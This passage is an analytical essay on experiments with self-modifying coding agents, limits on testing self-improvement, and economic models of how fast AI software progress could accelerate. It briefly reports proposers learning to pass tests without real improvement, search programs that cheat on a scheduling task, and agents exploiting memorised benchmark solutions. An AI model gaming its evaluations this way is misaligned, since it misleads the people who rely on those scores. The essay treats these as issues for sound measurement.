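Huxley-Gödel selection, which judges agents by their own and their descendants' results, makes no predictions about edits and tests every new agent. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, full prediction scored 1.9 points higher than Huxley-Gödel selection (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 4.7), so the difference may be due to chance. Full prediction scored 2.8 points higher than prediction from the parent's score alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.0), which is better evidence that the text of an edit helps predict its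 value.

Every method used the same number of task attempts, 8,496 on HumanEval+ and 9,280 on Polyglot, so the experiment shows better results from the same amount of testing, not from less. Huxley-Gödel selection used nearly all of its attempts on 176 or 144 new agents. The prediction method used most of its attempts to collect data for the formula, then tested only 24 agents. On HumanEval+, the search itself took 1,200 attempts, about a seventh of the total. A system that could reuse one formula for many searches would avoid most of its testing, but each run fitted a new formula, so nobody knows whether a formula from an earlier search would work in a new one.

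### Why no test can be right about every program

Testing on more tasks reduces random error, but no automatic test can judge every possible program correctly. Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) for tests that always finish. They use a simple true score, which is 1 if a program eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A perfect test would accept exactly the candidates with a higher true score than the current program.

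Suppose such a test exists and the current program outputs 0. Now consider a candidate that does the following:

1. It runs the test on the current program and itself.
2. If the test accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the test rejects it, it outputs 1.

If the test accepts this candidate, it has accepted a program that is no better, and if it rejects the candidate, it has rejected a real improvement. The candidate can refer to itself because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own code, and it always finishes because the test does.

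A test can easily avoid just one kind of error, either by rejecting every change so that it never accepts a useless one, or by accepting every change so that it never misses an improvement. The Gödel machine avoids accepting useless changes because it requires a proof that each change is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that any test of this kind must miss infinitely many improvements under their score.

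Moser and colleagues prove that it is also impossible in general to find one improvement in a list of proposals, even if the system doesn't have to judge all of them correctly. Their list contains one program that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and every other entry is a copy of the current program. Making the test random doesn't help either. If a random test always finished and was wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs, an ordinary program could try all its possible coin tosses and take the majority decision, which would give a perfect test. Hiding the test from the proposer makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but it still exists.

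### What time limits restore

The proof fails if the score counts only what a program does within T steps. A search can then run each of B candidates for at most T steps and return the first that beats the current program. If producing a candidate takes at most T′ steps, the whole search takes at most about

T + B × (T + T′) steps

The search accepts only a candidate with a higher limited score, and it finds one if there is one among the B candidates. The self-referential candidate is no longer a problem because it has to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

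These guarantees cover only the limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program can solve six tasks, but none within the time limit, so its limited score is 0 and its true score is 6. An update makes it solve one task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another at any speed. The limited score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 5. After two more such updates, the program solves three tasks within the limit and can't solve the other three, so both scores are 3. With 2k tasks, k such updates raise the limited score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k.

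This can happen even when there are no random errors and no candidate is designed to deceive the test. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for most rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. If the longer test takes ten times as long and the system runs it after every twentieth round, total testing time rises by half. It is still an open question how much the true score can fall between long tests when proposals adapt to the schedule.

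### From the worst case to the usual delay

The delay depends on how often a system proposes candidates that its test misjudges. The impossibility theorem shows only that every test misjudges some candidate, so it doesn't give a typical waiting time. If a test wrongly rejects one real improvement in a thousand, the system needs on average only 0.1% more proposals before it accepts a real improvement. If the test rejects half of them, the system needs twice as many proposals, even if a perfect test is possible in that setting.

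These frequencies can change during a run. As Moser and colleagues point out, a proposer with access to the pass/fail results can learn to predict them, and may then produce more candidates that pass without being better. Developers can measure the rate of false acceptances by checking accepted changes on tasks that the system never uses, as Gao and colleagues did. To measure how many real improvements the test rejects, developers must also check some of the rejected candidates.

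## How fast have self-modifying AI agents improved in experiments?

In experiments with self-modifying agents, improvements are rare, tests are unreliable and computing costs are high. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues published an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2024. Its starting program uses a language model to improve any code it receives. The researchers applied this program to itself and scored each new version by the quality of its solutions to other tasks. The language model generated known search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, but the model itself never changed.

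Zhang and colleagues object that such a score doesn't always reflect the skills an agent needs to modify itself, so their Darwin Gödel Machine tests its agents on coding tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues started each run with one simple agent and made 80 proposals. They ran the system on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real Python projects, and on Polyglot, which has 225 tasks in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to the agents for both benchmarks and worked on the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini worked on the Polyglot tasks.

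To choose which stored agent to modify, the system gives each one a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solved 20%. After nine working offspring its weight falls to 0.05, and the two agents are about equally likely to be chosen.

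OpenAI's o1 model then reads the chosen agent's code and the log of a task it failed, and suggests one general improvement for the agent to make. Neither o1 nor the rule for choosing agents changes during the run, so the system can recursively improve how it writes changes, but not how it decides what to change or which agent to build on.

On SWE-bench, the share of test tasks solved rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included an improved editing tool and a procedure that makes several attempts at a task and uses a model to pick the best.

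The search used only 50 of the Polyglot tasks, and the same agent scored 38.0% on those, up from 14.0%. That is a gain of 24 points, compared with 16.5 on the whole benchmark. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one inflated by luck. The SWE-bench figure also comes from tasks that the search used, so it may be too high as well.

### How much of the gain came from self-modification?

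Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The table gives each version's best score, the share of its offspring that could still edit code, and the estimated cost of one run on SWE-bench. The Polyglot scores are from the search tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Usable offspring | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% | $22,000 |
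| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% | $10,000 |

When the first agent wrote every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The Polyglot score rose by 14 points, compared with 24. About 60% of the gain therefore did not require recursion, because the first agent could keep improving its successors' code without becoming a better programmer itself.

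The system that kept only its latest working agent hardly improved. It didn't check whether a change helped, so it kept harmful changes as long as the agent could still edit code. A system that always modifies its best agent is a fairer comparison, and the full system with the archive beat it by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

All these versions made 80 proposals, but the full system cost more than twice as much as the cheaper ones. It produced 41 usable agents, compared with 26 when the first agent wrote every change. Testing a usable agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, or about $14,000 for 41 agents and $9,000 for 26. The full system also ran longer tests on its best agents, and better agents tended to use more computing per task. With another $12,000, the version in which the first agent wrote every change could have made many more proposals, but it might still not have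 matched the full system, since its gains tapered off early.

The differences are also uncertain. If both SWE-bench scores come from 200 tasks, the 11-point advantage over a fixed writer has a standard error of about 5 points, not counting variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% on the search tasks with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

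### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging agents by their descendants

Wang and colleagues used completed searches to test the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. They measured each agent's improvement potential as the highest score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself. They correlated this potential with the number each system uses to choose agents.

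| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures give more weight to agents whose estimates rest on more tests. The first two systems use an agent's own benchmark score, which only weakly predicted how well its descendants would do.

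The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimated potential = tasks solved by the whole line ÷ tasks attempted by the whole line

For example, agent A solves 20 of 50 tasks and its two offspring solve 30 and 35 of 50. Agent B solves 25 of 50, but its offspring solve only 10 and 15. B's own score is higher, at 50% compared with 40% for A. But the estimates combine each agent's results with its offspring's, giving 85/150 (57%) for A and 50/150 (33%) for B, so the system favours A.

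When measuring the correlations, Wang and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of each estimate, so that the estimate didn't include the result it was supposed to predict. Part of the correlation may still come from the system's choices, because the agents it favours get more descendants, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

For each agent, the system draws a random success rate consistent with the results of the agent's line, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. Draws vary widely for lines with few results, so agents from those lines are sometimes chosen even when their estimated success rates aren't the highest. As the budget runs out, the system narrows the draws and concentrates on the lines that have done best.

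It also runs fewer tests on each agent. It creates a new agent whenever the number of task attempts so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 attempts, this rule allows about 55 agents, with an average of about 15 attempts each. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses 60 attempts per usable agent, so it could test only about 13 such agents with the same 800 attempts.

This estimate is a practical substitute for Wang's 2018 score, which ranked programs by their expected number of steps to a known target. It needs neither a target nor a list of every program's possible proposals, because it uses results the search has already collected. It doesn't predict how many steps remain, but an acceptance test needs only a ranking of the programs. The ranking is least reliable for new agents, which have no descendants yet.

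### Better results or less computing?

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems, giving each the same starting agent, the same language models and a budget of 800 task attempts. For SWE-bench, they used the first 60 tasks from the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests.

| System | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench CPU-hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | none | 20.3% | none |
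| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The differences in score are small. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, which would mean the two agents solved 18 and 16. Two extra tasks on each benchmark are weak evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search is better.

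The saving in CPU-hours is much larger, a factor of about 2.4 on SWE-bench and nearly 7 on Polyglot. But the finished runs all used the same number of task attempts, so the saving came from running those attempts more efficiently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job as soon as a processor is free, instead of creating an agent and then waiting for all its tests to finish. CPU-hours also exclude computing on the servers that run a model such as GPT-5, and that computing probably fell much less.

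### The Mendel Gödel Machine: more evidence for each change

Earlier systems base each change on a single failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two other ways to decide what to change. An agent can compare its logs from different tasks to look for a recurring weakness, or compare its log with that of an unrelated agent that attempted the same task. Both methods reuse logs the search already has, so they need no extra tests.

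Comparing failures from different tasks could reduce the number of proposals an editor needs to find a fault. As a simple model, suppose a task depends on ten components of the agent and only one is faulty. After a single failure, an editor that picks a component at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only three components with the first, the editor can pick from those three. Its chance rises to one in three, and the average number of proposals needed falls from ten to three.

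Liu and colleagues prove such an advantage in a model of this kind, but they assume that the comparison reliably narrows down the cause. Comparing two failures with different causes could point the editor to the wrong components. The advantage disappears in their simulations if comparisons don't improve the chance of a repair.

They then compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same Qwen model and starting agent for both. Each search had 24 proposals and 200 task attempts.

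| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot search tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The difference is only three tasks on SWE-bench and about nine on Polyglot. The agent scored almost the same, 93.3%, on the full Polyglot benchmark. The changes also helped on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where the agent from the Polyglot search solved 26.7% of a sample, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the agent from the Huxley-Gödel search.

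Liu and colleagues also tested the system with each new method removed in turn. Without comparisons across tasks, it scored 79.7% on Polyglot. Without comparisons between agents, it scored 74.6%, which is below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though it could still compare across tasks. Comparisons across tasks may help only when combined with comparisons between agents, or the difference may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

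### Fast tree search: asking a model before testing

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, try to reduce the cost of testing. In their system, a language model acts as a judge, reading the code of a new agent and comparing it with up to ten of the strongest existing agents. The system combines all the judge's decisions into one ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength θ and assumes that

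probability that agent i beats agent j = θᵢ ÷ (θᵢ + θⱼ)

If one agent has twice the strength of another, the judge should prefer it two times out of three. The system can then modify a promising agent before its benchmark tests have finished. It chooses which agents to modify by their ranks with the judge and on the benchmark, and is less likely to choose those it has already chosen often.

Fu and colleagues put the cost of writing a change at about $0.12, ten comparisons by the judge at $0.44, and a test on 50 Polyglot tasks at $6. The test accounts for over 90% of the total, so halving the cost of writing changes would save less than 1%. The comparisons add only about 7% to the cost of writing and testing a change.

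The judge was most useful in a search on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent with the highest score during the search solved 19 of 50 tasks, up from 14 for the starting agent. But in three repeated tests on all 89 tasks, it averaged 28.1%, slightly less than the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge's top-ranked agent solved 18 of 50 tasks during the search but averaged 36.7% in the repeated tests. The judge had detected that the higher-scoring agent's main new feature was switched off by default. Only one search used this judge, so it is unclear how often it would choose so well.

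### Which comparisons are valid?

These systems' scores are hard to compare because they use different language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-5-mini, the same agent solved 40.0% of a 60-task set before any self-modification. The Mendel Gödel Machine's search used a newer Qwen model and began at 68.3%, higher than the final scores of the other two systems.

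Comparing systems by their gain per proposal can be misleading. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points from 80 proposals, or 0.38 points per proposal, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 16.7 points from about 55, or 0.30. The Darwin Gödel Machine is ahead by this measure, but it came second when both systems used the same models.

| Comparison | Scores | Same models? | Other problems |
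|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley and Darwin, Polyglot | 30.5% and 27.1% | yes | a difference of about two tasks |
| Mendel and Huxley, Polyglot | 93.2% and 77.9% | yes | few runs |
| Fast tree search and Huxley, Polyglot | 31.1% and 30.5% | yes, with a Qwen judge | apparently different task sets |
| Fast tree search and Darwin, Polyglot | 35.1% and 30.7% | no | different numbers of proposals |
| Mendel and Darwin, Polyglot | 93.2% and 30.7% | no | different starting scores |

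Fu and colleagues list the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score as 30.5% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 225 gives that percentage, while 18 out of 59 does. Their own score of 31.1% corresponds to 70 out of 225. The two scores therefore probably come from different sets of tasks, and the 0.6-point difference would be negligible even on the same tasks.

They also limited their search to 30 proposals to match the earlier budget of 800 task attempts. But their test uses 4 tasks to weed out broken agents and 50 more to score the rest, so the budgets match only if at most 13 of the 30 new agents went through the full test. Their run used fewer CPU-hours, 224 compared with 347, though this again counts only the time on the machines running the agents, not the language models.

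In the comparison with the Darwin Gödel Machine, o3-mini solved the tasks in both cases, but other models wrote and judged the changes. Fu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write the changes, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available, and the stronger GPT-5.4 to judge them. Without the judge, their search scored 29.8%, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. The better result with the judge may be due as much to GPT-5.4's knowledge of good code as to the search method. The number of proposals the run needed is also unclear, because the paper's text gives 30 and a table gives 20.

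### Counting tokens instead of proposals

Even two proposals from the same model can use very different amounts of computing. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They ran 600 searches, each with 200 rounds of proposals, across five tasks and three methods, including AdaEvolve. The searches were for programs to solve a given problem, not for better agents.

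The evolutionary methods used an average of 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per proposal, depending on the task and method. On one task, the highest average was 1.9 times the lowest. Independent sampling, which writes each program from the task description alone, used only 4,100 to 6,000 tokens per proposal because its prompt didn't include earlier programs. A comparison with equal numbers of proposals therefore gave the evolutionary methods about six times as much computing as independent sampling.

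The prompts also grew during a search, as the programs and the stored material became longer, so even if the number of proposals between improvements stayed the same, the number of tokens between them would rise. A graph of scores against proposals would not show this slowdown.

With equal numbers of tokens, the evolutionary methods outperformed independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about placing points so that they form no small triangles, the advantage was 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage disappears when they count tokens and remove programs that cheat. But the advantage was already small on most tasks when they compared equal numbers of proposals, and in their final table, switching to equal numbers of tokens lowers the average only from 9% to 7%.

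Removing the cheating programs mattered more on one task, scheduling 300 database transactions. The best program appeared to be five times as good as the best independent sample, but it had scheduled only three of the transactions. When Oved and colleagues required programs to schedule every transaction, the advantage fell to 2%. But their comparison may underestimate evolution, because it stops at the budget covered by the independent samples, when the evolutionary searches were still improving.

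A fair comparison of self-modifying agents should include the tokens used in testing. The Mendel and Huxley searches come closest to allowing this. Both made the same number of proposals and task attempts, and Liu and colleagues report that their different operations used similar numbers of tokens on average. The two searches should therefore have used similar numbers of tokens in total, so the Mendel Gödel Machine's larger gain on Polyglot probably holds per token as well as per proposal.

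A useful test would give the starting agent the same number of tokens to make many independent changes to itself, then keep the best result. The main experiments on these systems don't include this test. The fixed-writer version of the Darwin Gödel Machine is similar, but it still builds each change on earlier ones.

### Do the waits get longer?

The published results give the timing of few improvements, which makes it hard to tell whether improvements become rarer as a run continues. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, Zhang and colleagues report that two ancestors of the best agent, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so the best agent must have appeared after iteration 56.

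This shows that progress had not stopped by then, but it doesn't show that the waits stayed short. If all 80 proposals had been independent draws, the waits between new best scores would have tended to lengthen in proportion to the number of proposals, and there would still have been a 30% chance of a new best score in the last 24.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a longer run, with 8,000 attempts on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its rule for creating agents allows about 220 agents in that many attempts. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from another version of SWE-bench that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so at least part of the gain was real. However, Wang and colleagues give only the first and last scores, which don't show whether the improvements came steadily or nearly all at the start.

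Recording every improvement in several runs could show whether improvements come at a steady rate or slow down as they would if each proposal were an independent draw. In 80 independent draws, about five set a new best score, and on average only 0.7 of those fall in the second half. If five improvements came at a steady rate, 2.5 would fall in the second half. Over ten runs, that adds up to about 7 late improvements for independent draws and 25 for a steady rate, a difference that would be easy to see. Researchers would also have to retest each new best agent on fresh tasks to rule out false improvements.

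Faults in SWE-bench Verified could also lengthen the waits. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks that its models had often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. If an agent fails all 82, they make up a third of its failures when it solves half of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 42% when it solves 61.4%. As the agent improves, a system that picks a failure and tries to repair its cause would then waste a growing share of its proposals on tasks where the agent had done nothing wrong.

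The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. This matters less when comparing agents within one search, because the first and last agents use the same model. It may still distort the gains if a later agent is better at getting the model to reproduce memorised solutions.

### Does an unchanged model set a ceiling?

All these systems rewrite the code around a language model but leave the model alone. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that such a system must eventually stop making substantial gains. They assume that a given model has a highest possible score V*, whatever code surrounds it. If the system starts at V₀ and never falls back, then

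sum of all gains ≤ V* − V₀

If an agent starts at 20% and its model's ceiling is 60%, for example, it can make at most 20 gains of two points or more. The ceiling does not limit the time between those gains. The benchmark's maximum of 100% also limits the number of gains, so the model's ceiling matters only if it is below 100%.

The system's gains need not shrink steadily before it reaches the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a tool for running tests in isolation, which lets it check changes it could not check before and may lead to a new series of improvements. They propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed and add such tools one at a time, but they have not run it. They also assumed, rather than measured, that there is a ceiling below 100%.

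Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other models in the best agent from their SWE-bench search, which gives some evidence about the role of the model.

| Model solving the tasks | Starting agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The three models scored about the same with the starting agent but very differently with the improved one, so a low starting score is poor evidence that a model can't score much higher with a better agent. o3-mini may have scored lower than the other models with the improved agent because it is less able to benefit from a better agent, or because the search adapted the agent's code to a Claude model.

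Some changes hardly transfer to other models. The best agent from the Polyglot search more than doubled o3-mini's score, from 14.2% to 30.7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose only from 32.0% to 33.3%, a gain of three tasks out of 225. Much of the search may have gone into working around weaknesses in o3-mini that other models didn't have.

Replacing the model can bring larger gains than rewriting the code around it. Anthropic asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, its model made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 a later model made it about 52 times as fast. This 17-fold increase is between different foundation models, not successive versions of an agent in one self-improving loop, so we can't use it to estimate how many proposals such a loop would need for a similar gain.

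## Does a better program find the next improvement sooner?

A better program finds the next improvement sooner only if its search has sped up by a larger factor than improvements have become rarer. For a system that makes proposals at a steady rate,

average wait = 1 ÷ (proposals per day × chance that a proposal is an improvement)

If a new program makes three times as many proposals a day as its predecessor, but improvements are half as common among them, the wait for the next improvement falls by a third. If improvements are a fifth as common, the wait is 67% longer. The wait depends only on the number of proposals a day multiplied by the chance that each one is an improvement, so doubling that chance helps as much as doubling the number of proposals.

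### A race between speed and rarity

Let the proposals be independent, with scores that have an exponential tail, so that a proposal scores above x with probability e^(−Lx). The rate L measures how quickly high scores become rare. A program with score x makes e^(cx) proposals a day, where c measures how strongly a better score speeds up the search. Then

average wait at score x = e^(Lx) ÷ e^(cx) = e^((L − c)x) days

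As the score rises, the waits get longer if c is below L, stay the same if c equals L, and get shorter if c is above L.

To see how such a search develops over time, we can follow N, the number of proposals so far. The best of N scores is about (ln N)/L, so the current program makes e^(c(ln N)/L) proposals a day, which equals N^(c/L). If ρ stands for c/L, then

dN/dt = N^ρ

where dN/dt is the number of proposals per day. For any ρ other than 1, dividing by N^ρ and integrating from N = 1 gives N^(1−ρ) = 1 + (1 − ρ)t.

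| Ratio ρ = c/L | Proposals after t days | Best score after t days |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (1 + (1 − ρ)t)^(1/(1−ρ)) | ln(1 + (1 − ρ)t) ÷ (L(1 − ρ)) |
| equal to 1 | e^t | t/L |
| above 1 | (1 − (ρ − 1)t)^(−1/(ρ−1)) | infinite at t = 1/(ρ − 1) |

When ρ is below 1, the score grows only with the logarithm of time, as in a search that never speeds up, but with a larger multiplier. At ρ = 0.5, it eventually grows twice as fast as at ρ = 0. When ρ is 1, the score rises at a steady rate. When ρ is above 1, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time.

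The equation leaves out luck because it treats the best score as a smooth function of N. In the random version, each improvement multiplies the average wait by L/c. If c is 0, the average wait is infinite from the first improvement onwards, as record theory predicts, but any positive c makes it finite. If ρ is 1.5, the average waits are 1 day, 2/3 of a day, 4/9 of a day and so on, for a total of 3 days, compared with 2 days in the smooth version.

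An example on a realistic scale is a system that has tested 80 proposals and now tests 40 a week, the average pace of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run. The table gives the total number of proposals from then on.

| Ratio ρ | After 2 weeks | After 3 weeks | After 3.9 weeks | After 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 200 | 236 | 880 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 245 | 312 | 2,880 |
| 1 | 217 | 359 | 562 | 1.8 million |
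| 1.5 | 320 | 1,280 | 128,000 | infinite after 4 weeks |

No real system could follow the last row to the end. After 3.9 weeks, it would have to make about 2.6 million proposals a week. If each still took a little over eight hours to write and test, the system would have to work on about 128,000 at once. If it could search at most 100 times as fast as at the start, it would reach that limit after 3.1 weeks. The best score would have risen by about 3.1/L by then, and would rise by only another 4.7/L in the rest of the year. The tail must also end if the score has a maximum or the set of programs is finite.

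### The same condition on a different scale

With a power-law tail, the best of N proposals scores about N^(1/μ). If a program with score y makes y^k proposals a day, then

dN/dt = N^(k/μ)

The ratio k/μ now determines which of the three cases applies. If μ is 2, the best score grows with the square root of time when k is 0, in proportion to time when k is 1, and exponentially when k is 2. When k is 3, the score reaches infinity in finite time.

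These are the same model on two scales, since the logarithm of a power-law score has an exponential tail. Relabelling the scores therefore can't change whether the waits shrink, which depends on how search speed changes as better programs become rarer. If the tail is exponential but the search speed is proportional to the score, doubling the score squares the number of proposals needed and doubles the speed, so the waits lengthen almost as much as they would without any speed-up.

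### Research as a search

Economists have used similar models to explain why growth needs more and more research. In Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), researchers draw new production techniques from probability distributions, and breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances. The model explains why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

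We can see why in the simplest case. Sixfold growth over 40 years is about 4.6% a year. After N draws, the next one has about a 1/N chance of being a breakthrough, so if the total number of draws also grows by 4.6% a year, the number of breakthroughs per year stays constant. With a power-law tail, each breakthrough raises productivity by the same percentage on average, so productivity grows steadily. In this case k is 0, because better technology does not make the researchers faster.

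*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) shows that tails thinner than a power law can produce steady percentage growth if the number of draws grows combinatorially. With n components that can each be included or left out, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the best of 2ⁿ draws from an exponential tail with rate L is about 0.69n/L. If the number of components grows exponentially, so does the best score. A self-improving system can grow this way only if it can find good combinations without testing most of them, since 100 components give about 10³⁰ combinations.

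### How strong would the feedback be?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers what would happen once AI systems do all the research that improves AI. Forethought, a research organisation, counts as software everything that makes AI better apart from additional computing power, such as algorithms, training data and the code around a model. Software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. The amount of research labour is proportional to the level of software, S, and the computing power available for experiments stays fixed. The speed of progress is then

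dS/dt = constant × S^(1−β) × S^(λα)

Here β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and α is the weight of research labour relative to computing power. The exponent λ is below 1 because people or programs working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The equation for a power-law search has the same form, with β in place of μ and λα in place of k. Forethought's returns parameter

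r = λα ÷ β

therefore corresponds to ρ. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of software makes the next one 19% harder (2^0.25) but speeds up research by 23% (2^0.3), so the next doubling takes about 3.4% less time. If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take about 29 times as long as the first. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would initially make doublings about eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take about 11 days, and the whole series about 11 months.

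Forethought rules out infinite progress by assuming a ceiling on how far software can improve. It lowers r by an equal amount with each doubling of software, so that r reaches 0 at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress slows from then on. Forethought places the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system, but calls this estimate massively uncertain.

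Forethought starts its estimate of r from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times (a factor of about 2.6) each time the number of researchers doubled. It then makes several adjustments to the estimate.

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: computer vision data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
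| Improvements made after the main training count too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer develop algorithms for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The conclusion depends heavily on the first adjustment, because without it the other steps would bring r down to about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. Forethought bases this doubling on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Its range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a probability of about 60% that r is above 1. In the simulations, there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Forethought says it does not put much faith in the specific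 numbers.

### Fixed computing power and training time

An AI system may think up experiments a hundred times as fast as before, but if each one occupies the same processors for the same time, it can't run more experiments than before. In Forethought's formula, labour can partly replace computing power. With α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour alone has the same effect as a tenfold increase in both labour and computing power. If research always needed the two in fixed proportions, the extra labour would achieve nothing once computing power ran short.

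Forethought replies that more labour would make better use of the same processors, by choosing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and catching errors earlier. AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast thought that cutting their computing power to a tenth would slow their progress by only 40%. In another survey, five researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be if each researcher were replaced by 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a human. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. The estimates in both surveys are guesses about conditions that the researchers had not experienced.

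Measurements have not settled this question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an inconclusive attempt to use changes in relative prices to estimate how well labour can replace computing. They also cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. As an extreme case, they consider a model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays fixed, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become.

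Computing power could grow, though, because more capable AI can earn money that pays for more processors. Forethought therefore calls its assumption of fixed computing power conservative. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in a separate version of their model and expect it to be slower than AI's direct effect on research.

If a new model takes three months to train, a faster researcher can't start using it any sooner. Forethought's answer is to use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training must take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. By a rough estimate, the pace would otherwise double after five such doublings, so it now takes six. This hardly changes the simulation results. The probability of fitting at least three years of progress into one is 57% with retraining and 56% without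 it. But the calculation assumes that developers can keep shortening training indefinitely, and some steps, such as testing for safety or delivering results to users, may take a fixed time.

### The delay before an improvement helps

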